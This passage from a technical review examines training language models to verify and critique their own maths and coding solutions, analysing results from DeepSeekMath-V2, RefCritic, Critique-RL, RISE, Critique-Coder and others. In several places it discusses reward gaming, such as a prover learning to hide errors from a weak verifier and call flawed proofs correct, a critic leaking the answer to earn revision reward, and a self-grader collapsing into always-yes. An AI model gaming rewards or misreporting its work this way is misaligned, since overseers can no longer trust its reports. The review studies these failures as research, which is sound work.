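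Honesty pays only if the verifier is good enough, however. Suppose a proof has a fatal error, and the verifier scores it 0 with probability c and otherwise misses the error and scores it 1. Hiding the error earns 1 − c on average. Admitting it earns 0.24 when the verifier agrees and 0.76 when it doesn't, or 0.24c + 0.76(1 − c). The difference in favor of admitting is

0.24(2c − 1)

which is positive only if the verifier catches more than half of such errors. A writer that learned to produce errors the verifier usually misses would also learn to call those proofs correct.

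The verifier therefore has to improve along with the writer. Shao and colleagues alternated between training the two, starting each writer from the latest verifier's weights. To label new proofs without experts, they had the verifier analyze each proof many times. If one analysis finds a subtle error 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. But if each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, at least one of the 16 will report one 56% of the time. So the team had the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times and kept only those that a majority of checks confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

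The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Experts graded the proofs. These results came from a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and ran for up to 16 rounds of revision.

A smaller experiment gives more evidence about the model's self-assessments. On 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, the model wrote 32 proofs per problem and revised each one according to its own assessment. The proofs improved with more attempts, up to the limit of eight, and those the model rated highest were clearly better than average. The assessments seem to have been informative, although the team's own verifier graded the proofs.

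The paper doesn't compare this model with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's effect is unknown. Because the writer also started from the verifier's weights, it might have judged its own proofs fairly well without that reward. The 0.24 weight is one of the few published figures for how much a large model's training rewards self-assessment.

### Scoring a critique by the revision it leads to

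Another way to reward sound reasons is to give the critique to a solver and see whether the solver's next answer is right. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) adopted this approach in *RefCritic* after finding that accurate verdicts didn't guarantee useful critiques. They fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts and tested them on AIME 2025.

The Qwen2.5 critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. This contrast is weak evidence, because the solver initially got only 14.4% of the problems right, so rejecting every solution would have given a verdict accuracy of 85.6%. The other model, which had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, provides stronger evidence. It solved about half the problems, so its 78.9% verdict accuracy was far higher than a constant verdict would have achieved.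 Yet with its critiques, accuracy after revision was only 51.4%, slightly below the 52.1% it reached before fine-tuning.

RefCritic then trains the critic with RL, using the reward

R = R_j + λR_r

R_j is 1 if the critic's verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of 8 revised solutions that are correct, and it counts only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution. The solver that writes the revisions doesn't change during training.

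With λ = 1, this reward can separate the two critiques of 398. If one of 8 revisions reaches 408 after the critique with the invented reason, and seven of 8 do after the sound critique, the critiques receive rewards of 1.125 and 1.875. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which every verdict is right, which it can't do with a plain verdict reward. The drawback is the extra computation, since each step involves 1,024 critiques and every correct rejection requires 8 more solutions. Tang and colleagues therefore trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and only 300 with λ = 1.

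They also continued one run with λ = 0, which shows what the revision reward added. The table gives the Qwen2.5 solver's accuracy after one critique and revision.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then more verdict reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or then verdict and revision rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

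The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points over continued training on verdicts alone. Training on verdicts alone produced about four fifths of the total gain over the supervised critic, so the verdict reward made the critiques more useful even though it didn't score their reasons. A critic probably has to find real errors at least sometimes to get difficult verdicts right. For the long-reasoning model, the final stage raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered scores on the other two benchmarks, but there was no equally long verdict-only run for comparison.

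Tang and colleagues also tested the critics on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. Training raised the two models' scores from 49.7 to 68.0 and from 68.8 to 77.1, although neither was trained on step-level labels. This is good evidence that the critics' reasons became more accurate, but the published scores don't show how much of the gain came from the revision reward, the verdict reward or the initial supervised training.

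### Why the verdict reward has to stay

If a good revision is the goal, rewarding only the revision might seem enough. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter critic and a frozen solver on GSM8K. They tested three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right
- the change in correctness from the first answer to the second
- 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

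The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so the solver kept its right answers but rarely fixed wrong ones. Their similar effects make sense, because the critic can't change the first answer. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, and the solver changed more right answers to wrong ones.

For example, suppose that after a rejection, the solver fixes 10% of wrong answers and leaves 80% of right answers intact. If the critic assigns probability q to the answer being right, rejecting it adds 0.1(1 − q) to the expected value of the first reward and subtracts 0.2q. A critic that maximizes this reward rejects an answer only when q is below 1/3. Under the third reward, the penalty for losing a right answer is a fifth as large, so the critic rejects whenever q is below about 0.71. The verdict then depends on how well the solver revises as well as on whether the answer looks right.

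Critique-RL trains the critic for 500 steps on verdicts and then for another 500 on

R = R_refine + 0.2 R_dis

where R_refine is 1 for a right revision and R_dis is 1 for a right verdict. A penalty also keeps the critic close to the model from the first stage. The table gives results on MATH and includes CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision.

| Critic | 3B: verdicts right | 3B: accuracy after revision | 7B: verdicts right | 7B: accuracy after revision |
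|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 | – | 45.7 |
| Supervised only | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.6 | 51.8 |
| CTRL | 69.3 | 46.1 | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| Critique-RL | 82.8 | 48.6 | 85.2 | 58.4 |

Rejecting every answer from the 3B solver would have given a verdict accuracy of 63.1%. The supervised critic was barely more accurate than that, while Critique-RL's critic was clearly more accurate. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7% and accuracy after revision from 48.6% to 47.3%. Stopping after the first stage gave an accuracy after revision of 45.9%, but that critic had only half as much training.

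A more basic weakness of both methods is that a critic can earn the revision reward by solving the problem itself and writing "the answer should be 408", which the solver then copies. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that gave away the solution from their supervised training data, but neither team's RL reward penalizes such critiques. Some of the improvement after revision may therefore come from the critic getting better at solving problems. One control would be to give the solver only the critic's final answer and see how much of the improvement remains.

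### Learning from a version of itself that has seen the solution

A critic finds errors more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one. Chen Henry Wu and Aditi Raghunathan use this advantage in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, where the teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. The teacher sees the problem, the attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student sees only the first two and learns to write what the teacher would write.

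The student generates a critique, and training compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. Suppose the student has written "The error is in step" and gives "1" and "2" equal probability. The teacher can see that 17 × 4 should be 68 and gives "2" a probability of 0.9, so training moves the student towards "2". The full loss is

L = L_OPD + λL_RL

where L_OPD measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities (OPD stands for on-policy distillation), and L_RL trains the student with an ordinary verdict reward. Unlike the verdict reward, L_OPD gives the model a separate signal for every word of its reasons.

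Wu and Raghunathan trained Qwen3-8B as a critic on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. In their tests, one copy of the model solved a problem, another criticized the solution, and the first revised it, for up to 20 rounds or until the critic accepted. On problems that Qwen3-8B sometimes solved, the final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 attempts, the final accuracy with the trained critic was 5.5%. Training the critic only on verdicts helped slightly, and training it to imitate critiques that a teacher had written in advance didn't help.

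The authors also tried the approach from *DeepSeekMath-V2*, with GPT-5.2 in place of the meta-verifier, and found little effect. This is weak evidence against the original method, because GPT-5.2 had no special training for the role and the critic was a far smaller model.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the value of the reasons separately from the verdicts by replacing the critic's verdicts with the true ones and varying only the feedback. On the easier of the two problem sets, the untrained critic's feedback added 5.2 points over just stating that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained critic's feedback added another 3.2. This experiment is the most direct evidence in this section that better reasons help a solver, although some of the feedback may have helped by supplying part of the solution.

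The trained critic still invents reasons. One problem asks how many triples of numbers from 1 to 5 make (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The trained critic correctly rejects an answer of 54, but its stated reason is that the solution misses cases where two factors are even "but not both divisible by 2", which is impossible. Like the untrained model described earlier, it also rejects an elapsed time of 140 hours and then calculates the same figure. A teacher given the right answer can confidently reject a solution without finding the error, and the student may learn to copy that confidence.

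The solver was then trained inside the loop with the critic frozen, and was rewarded for a correct final answer. It had already stopped improving under solve-only RL. The table gives its accuracy over both sets of problems.

| Solver's training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solve-only RL | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Loop with its own untrained critiques | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Loop with the trained critic | 31.2 | 43.3 |

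The solver's first attempts, made without a critic, improved by 7.5 points, while more solve-only RL brought no gain. But 6.1 of those points came without a trained critic, so most of the improvement was due to practice at revising, not to better reasons. This practice helped possibly because feedback lets the solver sometimes succeed on problems where all its unaided attempts fail, which gives the RL algorithm something to learn from.

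### What laboratories disclose about large models

These experiments mostly used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Reports on much larger models describe how the developers grade answers but give little evidence of how learning to judge affects problem solving.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters. To train it for helpfulness and safety, the team uses a separate reward model, fine-tuned to predict human ratings from 1 to 5 without giving reasons. The reward model rates several responses together, and the team reruns it with each response in first place because the first rating is the least noisy. Each response's reward is the predicted probability of a 5 when it is in first place. The team adds rewards from AI judges and from automatic checks, such as whether a response stays under a word limit. Since the reward model has its own weights,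 training it on ratings doesn't directly change how the main model solves problems.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model in training also grades responses to tasks without an easily checked answer, using a written rubric, and RL trains its grading alongside its other abilities. DeepSeek credits this design with producing robust scores from little human annotation. It applies RL to specialist models and then trains the final model, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters, to match more than ten of them.

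DeepSeek's account of this training omits the share of grading prompts, the formula for the grading reward, and any comparison with a separate grader, so it can't show whether learning to grade made the model a better solver. It also doesn't explain what stops the model from grading its own work too leniently, which happened in the always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues found. Their safeguards relied on verdicts with known labels, and DeepSeek's human annotations may serve the same purpose. But Dash and colleagues tested only one model size, so it isn't clear whether a model as large as DeepSeek-V4 would need the same protection.

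## Whether checks inside the reasoning become more accurate

Almost all of the rewards described so far apply to judgements the model is prompted to make. But while solving a problem, a model has to decide for itself when to check its work and what to do with the result. S2R rewarded verdicts within the solution, in a fixed format, and this mainly reduced false alarms. FABSVer's model also writes a verdict in the same output as its solution, but the verdict comes after the answer, so it can't change that answer. The evidence about checks in ordinary reasoning comes from a few other studies, and much of it is weaker than their authors suggest.

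### How often RISE models write "verify"

In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues say that RISE models check their reasoning more often and more accurately. To measure this, they searched the models' responses for five words: "verify", "verifying", "recheck", "validate" and "re-evaluate". They recorded what percentage of responses contained at least one of these words, and how many of those responses ended in a right answer.

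Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of responses with a keyword was higher after RISE than after solve-only RL at all three model sizes. It was 7.80% versus 7.75% in the 1.5B model, 8.94% versus 7.85% in the 3B model, and 6.50% versus 5.45% in the 7B model. Even after verdict training, more than nine in ten responses contained no keyword. A separate count of words such as "wait" and "however" was also slightly higher after RISE at all three sizes.

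Part of the 3B increase probably comes from a copying error. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, and each model answered every problem 8 times, so any share of the 320 responses must be a multiple of 0.3125%. The published AMC shares for the 3B models, 14.29% and 18.18%, are not multiples of 0.3125%, and the same two numbers appear as accuracies elsewhere in the table. Without AMC, the average is 6.2% after solve-only RL and 6.6% after RISE.

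### How often those responses were right

Responses containing a keyword were also right more often after RISE, by 3.3, 1.7 and 6.5 points at the three model sizes. These averages weight every benchmark equally, although some had very few such responses. The table shows the counts for the 7B models, calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Solve-only RL: with keyword | Of these, right | RISE: with keyword | Of these, right |
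|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 212 | 133 | 243 | 159 |
| AMC 2023 | 23 | 2 | 26 | 10 |
| OlympiadBench | 442 | 118 | 463 | 133 |
| AIME 2024 | 12 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Minerva | 34 | 12 | 39 | 11 |
| All | 723 | 265 (36.7%) | 790 | 314 (39.7%) |

AMC accounts for 6.0 of the 6.5 points. The difference on AMC is eight correct responses, which could all come from one or two problems, since the model answered each problem eight times. If every response is weighted equally, the gain is about 3 points.

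The gains in the smaller models are even less convincing. Nearly all of the 1.5B gain comes from AIME and AMC, where 6 responses with a keyword were right after solve-only RL and 7 after RISE. If AMC is left out and every response counts equally, the 3B model's accuracy is lower after RISE (25.0%) than after solve-only RL (26.2%).

A large and reliable gain still wouldn't prove that the checks had improved. Suppose a model writes "verify" on ten hard problems and gets three of them right. If training leads it to write "verify" on ten easy problems as well, and it gets nine of those right, the accuracy of responses containing "verify" rises from 30% to 60% without any check changing an answer. This accuracy also rises if the model gets better at solving problems, because a response that was already right before the check counts as a success.

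The choice of problems clearly affects these results. On MATH500, the solve-only 7B model got 62.7% of its responses with a keyword right and 75.2% of those without one. The RISE model got 65.4% and 75.4% right. Both models probably wrote these words more often on problems they were more likely to get wrong. Recording the answer before and after each check, as Kang and colleagues did for other models, would remove much of this ambiguity.

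### The multiple of 30

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. The solve-only 7B model answers 222, then checks that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6, which is divisible by 3. These checks show only that 222 is a multiple of 6. The RISE model answers 2220 and checks that the number ends in 0 and that its digits add up to 6. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has internalized the skill.

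The RISE model's check is the better test because it would reject 222. However, the model had already reached the right answer, so the check didn't change it. The model probably also used the rule that a multiple of 30 ends in 0 to find 2220. If so, its check was better because its solution was better. A model that leaves out the rule when solving the problem might well leave it out when checking too.

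The check is also incomplete. The model concludes that 2220 is the smallest such number because it passes both tests, but 20220 and 22200 pass them too. The answer is right, but the check doesn't show that no smaller number passes. To learn whether verdict training had improved the model's checks, one could give both models a partial solution that ends in 222 and see which rejects it.

### Errors planted in partial solutions

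Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models trained only on verdicts. They collected solutions to 1,545 problems from several benchmarks, all written by the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used GPT-4.1 to rewrite them as partial solutions of varying length with mistakes inserted. They then had each model continue the reasoning from these faulty partial solutions and measured how often it reached the right answer.

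The model trained on verdicts succeeded clearly more often than both the untrained model and the model trained with RL only to solve problems, which did only marginally better than the untrained one. This is probably the best evidence that practice at judging finished solutions helps a model deal with errors halfway through a solution.

Better solving is unlikely to explain the whole difference. At 7B, the two trained models had nearly the same average accuracy when solving problems from scratch, although that average gives a 30-problem contest as much weight as MATH500. The test's 1,545 problems are almost as many as the six benchmarks contain in total, so most of them probably come from the larger benchmarks. If every problem counts equally, the model trained on verdicts is the better solver by about 2 points.

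The test has no matching set of sound partial solutions, so it can't measure false alarms. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems from scratch and 70% when it continues a sound beginning. If it discards every beginning and starts over, it will score 40% on the faulty ones. A model that catches half of the planted errors and repairs 60% of those will score 30%. The first model scores higher although it checks nothing, and starting over would lower its score on sound beginnings from 70% to 40%. The success rates Chen and colleagues report could reflect a tendency to discard beginnings whether or not they are sound, which verdict training might encourage if half the training solutions are wrong.

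The "Wait" test in *VeriThinker* included text without errors, and training on verdicts made the model more selective about when to write "Wait", not more distrustful overall. But that training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and a model can write "Wait" without finding the error.

The planted mistakes also came from GPT-4.1, so they may be easier to catch than the model's own. Tsui found that models correct errors much more easily when the errors are in a user's message. Chen and colleagues say they prompted the model with the problem and the partial solution, which could mean that the partial solution was in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If it was in the user's message, the test is closer to a correction task than to a check inside the reasoning.

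### Why the reasoning became shorter

Models trained on verdicts also used fewer tokens to solve problems. The average fell from 1,604 after solve-only RL to 1,227 after verdict training at 1.5B, from 3,273 to 1,936 at 3B, and from 4,458 to 1,152 at 7B. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgement recognizes when its reasoning is likely to be wrong, checks it then, and skips empty checks. The table gives the results for the 7B models.

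| Benchmark | Tokens: solve-only RL | Tokens: verdicts only | Reduction | Accuracy: solve-only RL | Accuracy: verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 2,353 | 823 | 65% | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| MATH500 | 2,437 | 783 | 68% | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 3,967 | 1,194 | 70% | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 4,543 | 1,168 | 74% | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 7,053 | 1,575 | 78% | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 6,397 | 1,369 | 79% | 18.1 | 11.7 |

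The reduction in length looks too large to come from better-timed checks alone. In the eight reasoning models Kang and colleagues studied, the text after the first candidate answer made up at most 48% of the tokens. If the solve-only model is similar, deleting all of that text would shorten its solutions by at most about half, so a 74% reduction must also have removed other reasoning. The largest reductions were on the two AIME contests, where the models make the most mistakes and checking should help most.

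A simpler explanation is that much of the gap may come from the solve-only model's reasoning getting longer during training. Solve-only RL often has this effect, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Verdict training never rewards a solution, so it doesn't directly encourage longer ones. The token counts don't include the untrained model, so they can't show how much each kind of training changed the length.

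Training on verdict prompts could also teach the model to write shorter solutions directly, because a verdict usually takes less text than a solution and the habit of answering briefly could spread through the shared weights. *VeriThinker* provides some evidence against this. Training on random labels didn't shorten the model's reasoning, even though the responses were as short as those with correct labels. But that experiment used imitation on models that already wrote very long reasoning, so the result may not apply to Chen and colleagues' RL.

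Under either explanation, the checks may still have become more accurate, and the planted-error test is some evidence that they did. The token counts add little to that evidence. It would be more useful to count the rechecks in each solution and measure what share of them found a real error.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training in a large model. When the model stops improving at solving problems, the developers start a phase in which it judges its own fresh solutions, with an emphasis on difficult cases. To discourage shortcuts, they tie the influence of the verdicts to the quality of the solutions. They report faster convergence and better solving, but we can't infer from this whether the checks inside the model's reasoning became more accurate.

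### Longer reasoning in Critique-Coder

In *Critique-Coder*, by contrast, the model trained with 20% critique prompts wrote longer reasoning on LiveCodeBench than the solve-only model. It also put more comments in its code and solved more problems. Ruan and colleagues say this confirms that critique training improved the model's reasoning and critique abilities.

Longer reasoning can help without better checks, though. Budget forcing, which makes a model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop, raised the 4B model's LiveCodeBench accuracy from 59.0% to 62.0% after four extensions, with no further training. Some of this model's lead over the solve-only model could therefore come from longer reasoning alone. Giving the solve-only model the same number of tokens would test this.

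Verdict training was thus associated with shorter reasoning in one study and longer reasoning in another, and both research teams took the change as a sign of better checking. The results may differ because the models copied the style of their verdict prompts. Ruan and colleagues trained models that already wrote long reasoning, and their critiques probably included long reasoning too. Chen and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models, which probably wrote much shorter verdicts.

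### Ten programs with 64 critiques each

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether the 4B model could choose among its own finished programs. The model wrote 10 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and critiqued each program 64 times. The team then picked the program with the most "true" verdicts, breaking ties in favor of the one with the shortest critiques, but this brought no improvement.

With so many critiques, even a weak judge should do well if its mistakes are random. Suppose a judge accepts right programs 90% of the time and wrong ones 70% of the time. Out of 64 critiques, a right program would get about 58 acceptances and a wrong one about 45, so the right program would nearly always win. The failure therefore suggests that the model repeats the same mistakes. It probably accepts some of its wrong programs almost every time, and more critiques would not fix that.

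According to Ruan and colleagues, critique training improves the reasoning before an answer is final, and the model can't apply this skill to a finished program without seeing the reasoning behind it. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of RL across several subjects, gives this idea some support. Models in the study judged their own work with and without the full chain of thought. With it, they judged consistently better in mathematics and coding but much worse in instruction-following.

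But the explanation fits poorly with how Ruan and colleagues trained the model. Every critique prompt during training showed a problem and a finished program, without any reasoning. The model failed at the task in the format it had practised. If it couldn't judge finished programs at all, it's hard to see what it could have learned from those prompts and used when solving problems.

Other models have judged finished work successfully. Zhang and colleagues deleted the chain of thought when the model wrote long reasoning, and the remaining write-up was still enough for verdicts to improve on majority voting. Singh and colleagues found that comparing pairs of programs helped a model choose among them, even without special training. Chen and colleagues tested their 1.5B models on four mathematics benchmarks by adding the model's verdicts to majority voting:

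| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Solve-only RL | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Verdicts only | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 |

The AIME gain is a single problem, but results on the larger benchmarks also favor verdict training. The judge can usually see the steps that led to the answer in these solutions, which is consistent with Ruan and colleagues' explanation. Zhang and colleagues' write-ups also contain some steps, whereas a program shows what it does but not why its author chose that approach.

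Two features of the training in *Critique-Coder* suggest other explanations. The programs in the training prompts came from another model, so the 4B model never practised judging its own mistakes, which probably reflect the same misunderstandings that affect its judgments. The lenient training labels could also have taught the model to accept programs that fail a few tests, which LiveCodeBench would mark wrong. Showing the judge the original reasoning along with each program would help separate these explanations, but Ruan and colleagues don't report such a test.

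### Reflections in right and wrong answers

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tried to improve reflections directly. They measure success with the effective reflection ratio, or ERR:

ERR = Σ aᵢRᵢ / Σ Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the number of reflection keywords in response i, and aᵢ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. ERR is the share of all reflection keywords that appear in correct responses. If a correct response contains "wait" 5 times and a wrong one contains it 15 times, ERR is 5/20, or 0.25.

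The measure doesn't assess individual reflections. It counts all 5 uses of "wait" in the right response as effective even if the model only repeated itself, and all 15 in the wrong response as ineffective even if the model caught real errors in some of those reflections. If every response contained the same number of keywords, ERR would equal accuracy.

In the first of two training stages, a model critiques its own solutions and is then fine-tuned on the critiques that reach a correct conclusion. The second stage is RL with a reward that combines answer correctness and a score from 0 to 10 for the reflections, given by a strong language model such as GPT-4o. The score can't exceed 2 if the model being trained calls a correct step wrong or confirms a wrong one. Reflections that locate and fix an error or check the result by another method score higher.

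The table shows the results on AIME 2024. The last column is a new calculation, the average number of keywords in a wrong response divided by the average number in a right one.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ERR | Keywords, wrong ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 55.6 | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| 7B, imitating its own right solutions | 57.9 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| 7B, critique fine-tuning | 60.2 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
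| 7B, then RL | 63.1 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 1.5B, before training | 40.2 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.5B, imitating its own right solutions | 37.3 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, critique fine-tuning | 41.3 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| 1.5B, then RL | 44.2 | 0.48 | 0.9 |

Critique fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy by 4.6 points, and RL added another 2.9. The 1.5B model gained 1.1 and 2.9 points. Better accuracy explains only part of the rise in ERR. If the 7B model had kept writing 3.6 times as many keywords in wrong responses as in correct ones, its higher accuracy after RL would have raised ERR from 0.26 to about 0.32. The rest of the rise came from a change in how the keywords were split between correct and wrong responses. The model may have learned to stop rechecking hopeless attempts, or to write "wait" more often on problems it was already going to get right.

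ERR can be misleading. Training the 1.5B model to imitate its own correct solutions raised its ERR from 0.32 to 0.43, a larger rise than critique fine-tuning produced, while its accuracy fell by almost 3 points.

The RL stage rewards the quality of reflections more directly than any other method in this section, but its judge, GPT-4o, may be too weak to assess them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 13.3% of AIME 2024 problems, while the 7B model solved 55.6% before this training. A judge that can't solve a problem often can't tell whether a reflection on it is right, and may reward one that only sounds careful.

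When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with only the answer reward or only the reflection score, its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed around 42% to 44%. With both, it peaked near 49%, but the main results give 44.2% for the combined reward, which is hardly better than either reward alone. Those results don't include a 7B model trained with only the answer reward, so ordinary RL might have produced the 7B model's 2.9-point gain.

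The team also had each 7B model critique and correct another model's answers to the 30 AIME problems. Before training, the model fixed one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong, for a final accuracy of 20.0%. After critique fine-tuning, it fixed four and spoiled one (33.3%), and after RL it fixed nine and spoiled one (50.0%). In all three cases, the model would have done better by ignoring the other model's answers and solving the problems itself. Training clearly improved how it responded to a critique prompt, but the test didn't cover unprompted checks.

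### Agents that run their own tests

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured whether ten agents' unprompted checks were accurate and whether those checks improved the result. The agents were models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In one task, an agent had to complete a proof in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The agent wrote a full proof, ran Coq, read the error message, repaired the proof and ran Coq again.

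For each attempt, language models identified the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and ran the official tests to find out whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although their instructions didn't ask for it. They caught 61.4% of wrong solutions, accepted 90.3% of correct ones, and repaired 49.4% of the errors they caught.

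The agents that completed the most tasks did not have the highest catch rates. GPT-5.5 completed 78.7% of the tasks and caught 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B completed only 26.6% and caught 69.8%. GPT-5.5's first solutions were right far more often, so its remaining errors were probably harder to detect. Similarly, if a model stops making easily detected mistakes during training, its catch rate can fall even though its checks are as good as before.

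Luo and colleagues then used imitation rather than RL to train three Qwen3.5 models to check their own work. Each model wrote a first solution, and a stronger model, GLM-5.2, then checked and repaired it. The team kept the successful attempts and trained the original model to reproduce only GLM-5.2's part. After training, the average accuracy of first solutions was 5.5 points higher, and the average gain from first to final solution rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points. As a share of the initially wrong solutions, that gain rose from about 24% to 35%. The trained models turned right solutions into wrong ones on fewer than 2% of tasks.

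These figures are good evidence that training can make unprompted checking and repair more useful. But they don't separate checking from repair, so the models may have become better at repairing errors without catching a larger share of them. Imitating GLM-5.2's complete attempts at the same tasks also raised the average gain, to 24.0 points, so some of the improvement came from learning from a stronger model. An agent's checks also differ from those in a chain of thought, because the computer returns an error message that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

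When a model can use only its own reasoning, its verdict may be partly determined before it writes the check. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studied Qwen3-8B as it judged solutions step by step. Changing the model's internal state could make it stricter or more lenient. The results suggest that its tendency to accept or reject a step may already be present at the paragraph break before the check. Training on verdicts could therefore shift this tendency without improving the reasoning that follows. However, the experiment used prompted judgements rather than checks made while solving problems, and the model had not been specifically trained to give verdicts.

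Zhao and colleagues changed a model's internal state so that it would follow self-checks it had ignored, but they didn't compare models before and after verdict training either. That comparison would show whether training makes a model act on its checks more often. Chen and colleagues' test, which uses planted errors, is still the closest available for models trained by RL on verdicts. The table lists the main results and the most plausible reason to doubt each.

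| Study | Measure | Result | Strongest alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (RISE) | Responses with a checking word, and how many are right | 5.45% to 6.50% of responses at 7B; accuracy up 6.5 points | Eight more right responses on AMC, and the choice of problems on which the words appear |
| Chen and colleagues | Right answers after a planted error | Clearly higher than before training or after solve-only RL | General distrust of partial solutions, since the test has no sound ones |
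| Chen and colleagues | Tokens per solution | 4,458 after solve-only RL and 1,152 after verdict training at 7B | Solve-only RL lengthened the comparison model's reasoning |
| Ruan and colleagues (*Critique-Coder*) | Length of reasoning and solving accuracy | Both higher than after solve-only RL | More reasoning helps even if the checks are no better |
| Ruan and colleagues (*Critique-Coder*) | Choosing among 10 programs with 64 critiques each | No gain | Training on another model's programs, with lenient labels |
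| Wang and colleagues (effective reflection) | Share of reflection words in right responses, AIME 2024 | 0.26 to 0.50 at 7B | Higher accuracy and a shift of the words towards right responses |
| Luo and colleagues | Gain from first to final solution | 19.7 to 27.0 points | Better repair learned from a stronger model, with no better detection |
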